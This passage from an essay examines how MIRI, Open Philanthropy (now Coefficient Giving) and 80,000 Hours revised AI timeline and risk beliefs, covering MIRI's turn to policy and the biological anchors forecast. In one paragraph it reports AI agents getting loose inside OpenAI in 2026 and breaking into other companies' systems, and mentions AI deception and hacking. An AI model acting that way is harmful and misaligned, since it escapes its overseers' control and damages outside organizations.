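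A median of 9 years from late 2023 is about 2032, close to the Metaculus median of July 2031 at the start of 2025. MIRI's dates were therefore fairly ordinary among people who follow AI closely, but its forecast of what would happen after AGI arrived was much more unusual.

### The research push of 2017 and its failure

In 2017, MIRI began a new line of research meant to find foundations for AI that people could understand and align, without relying on standard machine learning methods. It kept the work private, partly to avoid helping others build AGI sooner. The strategy came from Nate Soares, who had become executive director in May 2015 (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*).

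Soares did set some targets in advance. In the 2017 update, he predicted a score for the year's progress in each of five areas of public research, from 1 for limited to 5 for sizable. The update listed these scores next to the predictions and results for 2015 and 2016, so readers could easily see the misses. In error tolerance, for example, Soares had predicted a 3 in both earlier years and recorded a 1 in both. The scores did not cover the new private research, and MIRI said only that it would reassess that work in the fall.

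In December 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but the concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Part of the reason was that the work was going too slowly, given when AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He did not know whether to blame the failure on the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

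Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research. MIRI did not turn to other groups' methods because its leaders remained pessimistic about them. It also did not hold a fundraiser that winter because it wanted a firmer plan to show donors first. It could afford to wait because it had received about $6.4 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for new plans, supported its older research on a smaller scale and wrote up its general views. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". Spending fell by about 30% between 2020 and 2022, a modest cut for an organization that had abandoned its main project.

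| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.75 million | Alignment theory |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million (planned) | Start of the private research push |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | The push, until its leaders gave up on it |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | about $7.1 million | A book and policy work |
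| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | A larger campaign |

The figures for 2020 and 2022 were the highest and lowest of the period from 2019 to 2023. MIRI had no long contracts like those of an AI company, so it could have cut spending faster, but its leaders had no other plan that they believed in.

### A new chief executive and a new strategy

That changed in 2023. Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview in February, and in March he wrote in *TIME* magazine calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs. Policymakers and the public took the argument more seriously than MIRI had expected. Leading AI scientists and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI then signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

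MIRI changed its leadership during the same months. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, began running the organization on a trial basis in February, formally took over in June, and became publicly known as chief executive in October. Soares became president and kept a central role in setting strategy. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, and MIRI said this reflected the large weight his views already had. Because the three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, the board gave each of them a separate research budget.

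Bourgon set out the new strategy in the January 2024 update. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. Its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, its second was public communication in support of such an agreement, and research came third. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

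In May, Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, followed with a strategy to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Advisers had told Duleba to be more diplomatic and to stay within the range of respectable opinion. She rejected this advice because many groups already worked that way and because she thought diluted language could not produce laws as drastic as MIRI wanted. As a smaller first step, MIRI asked governments and AI companies to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects if they later decided to.

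MIRI has followed this strategy since. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from its governance team, compares several ways governments might handle AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except an off switch followed by a halt. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller, and MIRI released a draft treaty alongside it.

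The budget changed too. For 2026, MIRI (2025) projected $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which now included most of its governance work and still included a small amount of alignment research. MIRI had not known whether its old donors would fund a campaign, and its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Then Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together, these two gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

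### What MIRI revised and what it kept

MIRI gave up two beliefs, that technical research was the best hope of solving the problem in time and that governments were very unlikely to act. It dropped the first after three years of poor results. It revised the second quickly, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. But MIRI had earlier aimed most of its outreach at technical people, so it had little evidence about how politicians would react. A group that assumes governments won't listen has little reason to talk to them, which makes it less likely to find out if it is wrong.

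Few others in AI safety had expected governments to listen either. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 the conventional wisdom was that a global pause had little chance. He agrees that the field was right to invest more in a pause after that, but argues that some advocates now neglect to prepare for the possibility that the race continues.

MIRI replaced nearly its whole program but kept its underlying beliefs that takeoff will probably be fast and that the default outcome is human extinction. In 2017, MIRI saw fast takeoff as a reason to do the research first. By 2024, it saw fast takeoff as a reason to stop building AI, since the theory would not be ready and nobody would have time to learn during takeoff.

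### The case that the remaining beliefs are entrenched

Critics first point to how much AI has changed. Yudkowsky's early writing assumed hand-built programs and had little faith in neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He later admitted this was a mistake. In a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier noted that modern AI differs from what he imagined in 2008 in its architecture, training and what it needs to progress, but that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She argued that some of these differences should have counted against the story. For example, the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

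Matthew Barnett, a longtime critic who puts the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, made a related complaint in response to the May 2024 strategy. He wrote that MIRI rarely predicts anything new about the period before the disaster it expects, and that this makes its theory look unfalsifiable. He knew of no major MIRI prediction about AI from the previous twenty years that evidence had since confirmed.

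Another commenter argued that if an observation would make a belief more likely, failing to observe it must make the belief less likely. Suppose somebody gives fast takeoff a 60% chance, and expects a sudden jump between two generations of models with 50% probability if takeoff will be fast and 25% if it will be slow. Seeing the jump should raise the 60% to 75%, and not seeing it should lower it to 50%. Some MIRI staff became more pessimistic because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were so impressive, so weak models should have made them less pessimistic. Present-day AI can be a reason to believe the theory more strongly only if the theory predicts something about present-day AI.

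Several features of the organization could also make these beliefs hard to drop. The title of its best-known book states the conclusion without qualification, and its chair is the person most identified with the argument. For its first communications hires, Duleba looked for people "aligned with MIRI's perspective", which is reasonable in a campaign but leaves fewer colleagues likely to object. One reader of the January 2024 update worried that if alignment later appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose too much credibility to change its message. These are reasons to suspect entrenchment, but they don't show that MIRI misjudged any evidence.

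### MIRI's case that the evidence never counted against it

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view, answered Collier's charge in the comments on the 2025 fundraiser. Sabien said that the type of AI was never central to the argument, and that any system powerful enough to do what people most want from AI would be very hard to make safe, however it was built. In Sabien's view, neural networks make the problem worse because developers grow them through training and do not understand them part by part. Sabien compared the argument to predicting that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will win a game even though nobody can predict its moves.

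The comparison shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps toward it, but not that this is true of AI. People know from a great many past games that Stockfish wins, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. Another commenter in the 2024 thread pointed out that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can usually also say where the asteroid will be next month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own forecasts are far more detailed, defended MIRI on different grounds. He argued that a theory can only be tested against a rival, and that MIRI's theory and the optimistic ones make the same predictions until it is basically too late. If so, the lack of a test is bad luck for everybody and counts equally against both sides. Kokotajlo thought MIRI was better than the average intellectual at making specific predictions, but worse than some others who work on AI risk.

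Some recent evidence supports MIRI's position. Sabien said that MIRI had predicted behaviors that current systems now show, including deception and hacking. In a look back at the book's first year, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10% and that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

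This is stronger evidence that powerful AI is dangerous than it is for either of the beliefs MIRI kept. A 10% chance is alarming, but it does not make extinction the default outcome. The incidents also let researchers study serious failures while the systems were still weak enough to stop, which the fast-takeoff argument gave little reason to expect. MIRI can reply that fixes for weak systems won't work on strong ones, which nobody has yet been able to test.

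Some of the evidence did count against MIRI's view. Chatbots that mostly do what people ask are at least a little more likely if alignment is easy, so they should have lowered MIRI's confidence slightly. It is impossible to check whether they did, because MIRI gave no probability for a fast takeoff in its strategy updates of 2017, 2020 and 2024. The record is consistent with entrenchment, but it is equally consistent with people at MIRI seeing weak evidence on both sides and keeping roughly the same views.

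### Authors, new leaders and failed beliefs

Research on escalation of commitment suggests that the people responsible for a plan will be slow to give it up. Soares is a counterexample, at least for the research push. He set the strategy in 2017 and declared it largely a failure less than four years later, while some of his colleagues were still trying to rescue it. Because the research was private, nobody outside MIRI can tell whether he should have stopped sooner.

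The broader beliefs fit the prediction better. Yudkowsky and Soares have kept them, while some other staff were much more optimistic than Soares, according to a comment in the discussion of the January 2024 update. But those colleagues may have been more optimistic from the start, so the difference may not show who revised their beliefs more.

MIRI is a poor test of whether new leaders revise strategy more than incumbents do. Its strategy changed in the year Bourgon took over, but he had joined in 2012, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, and had been second-in-command since 2016. Soares called the handover "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo" and said Bourgon was better placed to use the political openings that had appeared. MIRI therefore seems to have chosen a leader to suit a change already under way. It had also made its most painful revision earlier, in 2020, under Bourgon's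 predecessor.

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI hired in 2023 to manage research, disagreed with putting policy first. In a footnote to the January 2024 update, Thiergart wrote that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. Thiergart wanted more experimental work and expected that, over the next one to three years, persuading AI companies and scientists would achieve more than regulation. MIRI published the dissent but still made policy its first priority.

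In the same update, Bourgon wrote that when one of MIRI's characteristic beliefs or strategies proves mistaken, the organization should "just ditch" it and try something else. MIRI's history has two striking examples of this, the research push and the organization's original purpose, though both predate the update. Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI reversed its purpose.

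Since January 2024 the visible effects have been smaller. Publishing Thiergart's objection is in the spirit of the rule, as is the 2026 plan to produce less new material and give more help to others raising the alarm. But the rule applies only once a belief has turned out to be wrong, and Bourgon did not say what would show that the beliefs about fast takeoff or extinction were wrong. Soares could tell that the research had failed because he could compare its progress with a deadline. MIRI has not set a comparable test for the beliefs it kept, such as how many years of near-human AI without a sudden jump would lead it to lower its estimate.

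## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving: from a thirty-year forecast to a short-timelines team

Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of MIRI's income in 2020, published a probability for its main assumption about AI and said what would have lowered it. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded much of the work on AI safety, so a bad forecast could also have misdirected the groups that depended on its money. People who dealt with the foundation in those years still disagree about whether that happened.

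### Ten percent by 2036

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He considered this estimate moderately robust and was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Without this view, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but it would not have ranked so highly. The high ranking therefore depended on the 10% estimate and did not require a median date.

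Karnofsky started with surveys of AI researchers. The one he found most useful implied a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2024 (using the median answer) or 2034 (using the mean). But he thought the respondents had answered without much thought, and that enthusiasm for their field might have biased them toward early dates. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career researchers who were also his close friends. They were working with three others on a list of the main unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly needed decades of trial and error.

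Karnofsky said he could have given a much lower probability if the list had been longer and more varied, or if these advisers had given lower odds. He would also have thought differently if surveys had pointed to much later dates, or if computers had clearly been decades away from the brain's estimated processing power. These are close to the signposts Dewar's planning handbook recommends. But the most important ones depended on the judgment of a few friends who worked in the field, a risk Karnofsky acknowledged.

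### How the biological anchors model works

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared *Draft report on AI timelines*, which examined the assumption with a formal model. In 2021 Cotra told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the most important question for the foundation's decisions was whether the chance of transformative AI arriving within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent.

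If Cotra found a plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI and could aim it at particular companies and techniques. If she had found none, the foundation would have shifted toward slower projects, such as working with high school students and trying to influence political parties over decades. Open Philanthropy had already been betting on the nearer dates before she wrote the report.

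Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody could afford that much. She began with the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, assuming that each synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, as cameras are less efficient than eyes, but a model could transform the economy without matching people at everything. Balancing these considerations, Cotra guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would have to perform about ten times as many operations a second as Carlsmith had estimated for the brain.

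That is the compute needed to run such a model, and training it takes vastly more. Nobody knew how much more, so Cotra used six guesses, which she called anchors, most of them based on biology. Three assume a roughly brain-sized neural network and differ in its "horizon", the time the network has to work on a task before it can learn whether it did well. The horizons range from seconds to years, and a longer one means each lesson takes more compute. The table gives Cotra's medians for the anchors, as a commenter quoted them in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum discussion that Yudkowsky started in December 2025.

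| Anchor | Basis for the guess | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 |
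| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 |

Epoch AI explains that Cotra divided 90% of the probability among these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The resulting distribution covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

Cotra then projected how much "effective compute" the largest AI project could afford each year, meaning the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. Effective compute grows when companies spend more, chips get cheaper or researchers find better algorithms. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, was trained with about 10²³ operations.

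The last step is to compare the two distributions year by year. The probability that somebody can afford a transformative model by 2036, for example, is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below what the largest project can afford that year. Cotra estimated this probability at about 15%, with a median year near 2050.

These are probabilities that the computation is affordable, not that anyone has built the AI. Cotra expected them to overstate the chance of such AI in the near future, when a lack of data or testing might hold it back, and to understate it in the distant future, when somebody would probably have found another way to build it. She treated the result as a rough central estimate and asked readers not to circulate the report widely, because its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view".

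People who used the framework arrived at dates both before and after 2050. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky called the framework the biggest input to his own timeline apart from his trust in other people's opinions, but his median was about 2060. He thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof, and he shifted his dates later to allow for that. He also knew several people who took a median of 15 years or less from the same report. Kokotajlo called the report the best thing anyone had written about timelines, but argued that the training requirement should be much lower, which brought the date far closer.

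### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022, about two years after she finished most of the report, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | At least 10% | Not needed for the argument |
| Cotra, 2020 | 15% | About 2050 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | – | About 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 35% | About 2040 |

A rise as large as 15% to 35% is correct only if what Cotra had learned was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The most important change was that she now thought less capable AI would be enough. She had pictured AI that could do nearly all remote work, science in particular, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting AI could soon do the rest. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by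 a factor of nearly ten, and AI had improved on several benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted.

Research on escalation suggests that people revise their own forecasts too little, and Cotra suspected this of herself. She wrote that a big revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, while a small one left some hope that it had been right. But she also described pressure in the other direction. Most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had heard constantly that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. She did not say which pressure was stronger, but she described both alongside the new numbers, which makes the revision easier to trust.

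Cotra did not expect the new forecast to change how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI. Shorter timelines were in theory a reason to move money to AI from areas such as biosecurity, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it could, because it had too few people to find and evaluate grants. She expected a larger effect on her tone, since she could now urge people more forcefully to work on AI safety.

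### What went wrong in the model

Most forecasters who follow AI closely now expect it well before 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes the forecast's error mainly to Cotra's estimate that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of about 10.7. The figures come from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI that forecasters in 2020 didn't have.

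Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, which is impressive given the size of the data center boom that followed. She didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Her big mistake was on algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, this mistake accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

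The middle of Cotra's distribution lies about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, closing that gap takes about 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years.

| Assumption about algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate (1.3 times a year) | 3.6 times | 22 |
| The study she relied on, unadjusted (1.7 times) | 4.7 times | 18 |
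| Measured progress (3.0 times), with Cotra's other inputs | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Measured progress, with measured growth in computation | 10.7 times | 12 |

With a 2020 start, the lower rate gives 2042 and the higher rate gives 2032. Cotra's actual model gave later dates because spending cannot keep growing so fast forever, but the comparison still holds. An updated version of the model gave 2030 when Crox put in the measured growth rates.

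Cotra relied on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not work directly on a goal that nobody had reached, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. As the table shows, dropping that adjustment would have moved her forecast only four years earlier. The choice of task was a larger problem, because later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

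Even the measured figure may be too low for recent years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Unlike the standard estimate of three, this estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training.

Critics in 2020 and 2021 mostly attacked the anchors, especially the one based on evolution, but these objections turned out to matter very little. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates. Yudkowsky argued that a new kind of AI would make the whole calculation irrelevant. No such AI has appeared so far, although he was right that the dates were too late.

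The blogger nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem when he pointed out that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and that Cotra said algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. Marius Hobbhahn, who reviewed the report in 2022, objected that she had entered some of the most important inputs as single values instead of ranges. Ranges would have widened her forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters now expect.

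Cotra had identified what Dewar's handbook calls a vulnerable assumption, but nobody at the foundation tested it hard enough. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model for Open Philanthropy added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It kept an estimate of algorithmic progress close to Cotra's. This might be a small case of entrenchment, with one team inheriting another's number, but better data was scarce, so a careful team starting from nothing might have chosen a similar one.

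### Did the thirty-year view control the money?

Yudkowsky opened the 2025 discussion because he had been criticizing Open Philanthropy in private and wanted to give people a chance to correct him. He believed that the foundation and much of the effective altruism movement around it had held timelines that were too long and had underestimated the danger. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding, and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He pointed to Cotra's report, which gave a 30-year median, and Carlsmith's, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative and that MIRI should address its funding requests to that outlook.

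Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or more pessimistic expectations had decided where substantial money went, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that staff had disagreed with one another or invited dissenters to speak would not be enough, because an organization can tolerate an argument without acting on it. He was also unimpressed by the published estimate of a 10% chance by 2036. He compared it to a man in an expensive suit telling the passengers of a sinking ship that, in his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week.

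Some who replied accepted part of the criticism. A former researcher at CHAI, an academic AI safety center that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that the foundation's view around 2020 was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher thought these beliefs had little effect on grants for technical research. People who think short timelines are unlikely still tend to plan for them because of the leverage argument.

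A commenter who posts as Buck went further and estimated that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than the ones Yudkowsky described. Buck said that many of the staff had believed in those shorter timelines and higher risks, and that they would have made very different grants if they had planned for AI in more than 30 years with a risk below 10%.

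The older documents support this reply. Karnofsky's 2016 post ties the foundation's priorities to the chance of AI within 20 years. Cotra said in 2021 that the foundation was betting on 10 to 20 years, and listed the slower projects it would otherwise have preferred. The foundation also funded MIRI, whose leaders were far more pessimistic than Carlsmith. The documents don't show how the foundation divided its money. Buck's "majority" is a personal impression, and nobody in the discussion sorted the grants by the timeline they suited.

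Yudkowsky has a better case about publicity. Most people associated the foundation with the date 2050. Karnofsky's median was a decade later, which fits Yudkowsky's memory that the leaders who disagreed with Cotra usually expected AI later. The former CHAI researcher denied that the foundation was trying to promote a date and said it published the reports to improve the discussion. But when the field's largest funder publishes a report, the conclusion will spread whatever the motive.

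Another commenter replied that many effective altruists had expected even longer timelines at the time, so the report had moved them in the right direction. Both effects could be real, because a median of 2050 would reassure someone who expected AI in 2030 and alarm someone who expected it in 2100.

The discussion also raised the broader question of how far a rough model should move anyone's beliefs when it is the best available. The former CHAI researcher called the argument behind biological anchors kind of crazy in an absolute sense, particularly the step that uses eyes and cameras to estimate the gap between brains and machines. He still thought it deserved a lot of weight because there was so little else on which to base beliefs about AI timelines.

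Another participant disagreed, arguing that writing out a model that is probably wrong only fleshes out one unlikely hypothesis and should hardly change the overall forecast. The former CHAI researcher accepted that reasoning but thought the framework had a reasonable chance of being roughly right. How much blame the foundation deserves for relying on the report depends partly on which of them is correct.

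### Secrecy and conformity

Some of the testimony suggests that Open Philanthropy's published views differed from what people close to it believed. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom the foundation treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and the commenter would not name the speakers. If it is accurate, it supports the defenders' view of who influenced the foundation's funding and Yudkowsky's view of what the public heard.

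Yudkowsky also argued that a funder's beliefs shape its grantees. He thought that researchers knew "where their bread is buttered", and that people who thought differently were less likely to get funding. He had no estimate of the size of each effect. The former CHAI researcher replied that the foundation's staff had worked hard to prevent this. One staff member refused to give him an opinion when asked, so that grantees would not tailor their views to the foundation's. The researcher found this frustrating because he and his colleagues had strong opinions of their own and did not plan to adopt anyone else's.

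Staff took the danger seriously enough to refuse, but refusing may not have removed it. A grantee who wanted to please the foundation and could not learn what its staff thought would probably have relied on the 2050 date in its published reports. Staff also seem to have been inconsistent, since Yudkowsky remembers them telling him plainly which views to address.

The former CHAI researcher agreed that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but guessed that they did so out of respect for its thinking rather than a desire for its money. He added that many people defer to Yudkowsky for the same reason. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Comparing how grantees' forecasts changed after they got funding with how similar researchers' forecasts changed without it could help separate them, but nobody in the discussion had such a comparison.

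Some evidence suggests that the foundation considered how its grants would look. A commenter recalled the foundation saying that it could have justified anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million for an early grant to MIRI, and that it chose the lowest figure partly for the signal it would send. According to another rumor in the discussion, academics had told the foundation that MIRI's staff were cranks. If concern about academic respectability affected the size of grants, it could have made unusual forecasts harder to fund even if the foundation's staff privately agreed with them. The larger grants that followed suggest that this concern faded or had little effect.

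It is still unclear whether Cotra's or Yudkowsky's dates were better. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in late 2022 had hinted at a similar date. By the commenter's reckoning, Yudkowsky will have been closer than Cotra if AI capable of killing everyone arrives before 2037, which the commenter thought 55% likely. Forecasts have since moved in Yudkowsky's favor. Yudkowsky replied to the commenter that he had always held that nobody knew the date, and that he had said Cotra's was too late only because people pressed him for a direction.

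### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

If grantees are reluctant to contradict a funder, it can pay outsiders to do so. On September 23, 2022, the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced an AI Worldview Prize for arguments that would change its views about AI. The announcement linked to Cotra's draft report. FTX went bankrupt seven weeks later, so the fund never made grants based on what it might have learned. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and had named the winners by the end of September.

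The contest had no obvious effect on Open Philanthropy's timelines. Cotra had made her large revision before either announcement. When the foundation later explained why it was in a hurry, it cited new AI capabilities, coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and its staff's own experience with the technology, and did not mention the contest. The contest could still have been useful, since an entry can change how people reason without changing their conclusion, and a funder may learn from a good argument that its existing view was right.

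A prize like this also has a built-in weakness, because the funder judges whether its own mind has changed. The loan officers who rated their own borrowers had the same kind of discretion. A stronger version would have the funder publish its probabilities and planned spending before reading the entries, and again afterward. Readers could then see whether an argument had changed the forecast, the budget or neither.

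### Planning for the next few years

Coefficient Giving's forecast and budget have both changed since 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that many experts, and the person who leads the foundation's work in these areas, now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The foundation has therefore sped up that work.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
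| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by the time of writing |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its grants of more than $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks came in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

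Decisions are faster too. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

In 2025 it also set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Claire Zabel leads the team as Managing Director, Short Timelines Special Projects (*Claire Zabel*, Coefficient Giving staff profile). The other AI teams each cover a subject and spread their work across a range of possible arrival dates.

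This arrangement limits the damage if the short forecast is wrong. Zabel's team can take on projects that would be pointless in 2040, and the other teams don't have to stop work that will be slow to produce results. It also lets the foundation prepare for an early date without agreeing that the date is likely. But a team named after a forecast has less reason than others to notice when the forecast fails, because its staff would be arguing for closing their own team.

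The new team and larger budget are also evidence in the dispute about the foundation's past. In 2026 the foundation gave shorter timelines as a leading reason to spend more and decide faster. If the leverage argument had already made short timelines its main concern, a shorter forecast should not have changed its plans much. This suggests that the old forecast had affected the scale and urgency of its work, even if it had little effect on which research it supported. Yudkowsky's charge is more plausible when limited to scale and urgency.

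But timelines are not the only explanation. Spending on biosecurity has risen about fivefold since 2024, nearly as fast as spending on AI, and the foundation is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare. It expects other donors to bring a lot of new money to these fields and wants organizations to be ready to use it. There are also more people and projects to fund than there were in 2020.

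A change of leadership may have helped. Emily Oehlsen, the foundation's president, leads its work on AI and biosecurity and previously led its global health and farm animal welfare work, according to Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*. The current head of the AI work took over in early 2025, and spending more than doubled that year. Similarly, new managers at the California banks were quicker to act on bad loans they had not made. However, Zabel had been running other programs at the foundation since 2018, so the foundation did not leave the short-timelines work to newcomers. AI was also changing quickly, and longtime staff changed their minds too.

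### What could be reversed if progress slowed

If AI progress slowed sharply in 2027 and most forecasters moved their median forecasts back to the 2040s, the approval rule would be the easiest to change. The foundation could require a second or third signature the next day, though that would not recover money already promised under the faster system. It could also give Zabel's team a new subject or move its members elsewhere. That might be awkward, but the team is small compared with the grants, and its staff have worked on other things before.

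The grants are harder to undo. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than twice what the foundation gave it in the previous four. The foundation can decline to renew these grants when they end, but by then the groups will have hired people and started long projects. The foundation has also encouraged grantees to pay higher salaries so that they can compete for talent, and salaries are harder to cut than computer rentals, which a group can stop within weeks.

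Most of this spending would still have some value if AI arrived later than expected. Alignment research would still be useful, and a new institute might do better with fifteen years than with two. Coefficient Giving says that most of its work is worth doing even under long timelines. The main loss would be the chance to spend the money later, when researchers might know more about which risks matter. Losses would be greatest on projects that made sense only if AI arrived early, and on grants that staff approved in two weeks when another month would have revealed a problem.

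The foundation also risks hearing mostly from people whose work it funds, such as Epoch AI and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who are among the most closely followed sources on how fast AI is improving. Greenblatt's public forecasts are some evidence against conformity, since in 2025 he announced longer timelines while many people around him expected AI soon. Still, as the grants grow, the foundation will find it harder to get an opinion on timelines from someone who does not depend on it.

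The end of each grant, probably 2028 for Redwood and 2029 for Epoch, is a natural time for the foundation to reconsider. Reconsidering would be easier to do well if the foundation said now what it expects AI to be able to do by then. In 2016 Karnofsky listed findings that would have lowered his estimate, but the 2026 plan is to keep growing "as long as we keep finding opportunities worth backing". That condition could still hold after AI progress had slowed, especially with so much new money creating opportunities.

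## 80,000 Hours: moving a whole organization toward AGI in 2025

Coefficient Giving gave its short forecast to a single team, while the careers charity 80,000 Hours changed nearly everything it does. On March 20, 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced on a public forum that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. Many of the forum's readers belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the charity is a common route into it. Readers argued with the staff for days, and one asked the charity to promise in advance to undo the change if AI progress fell short.

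### What changed and what stayed

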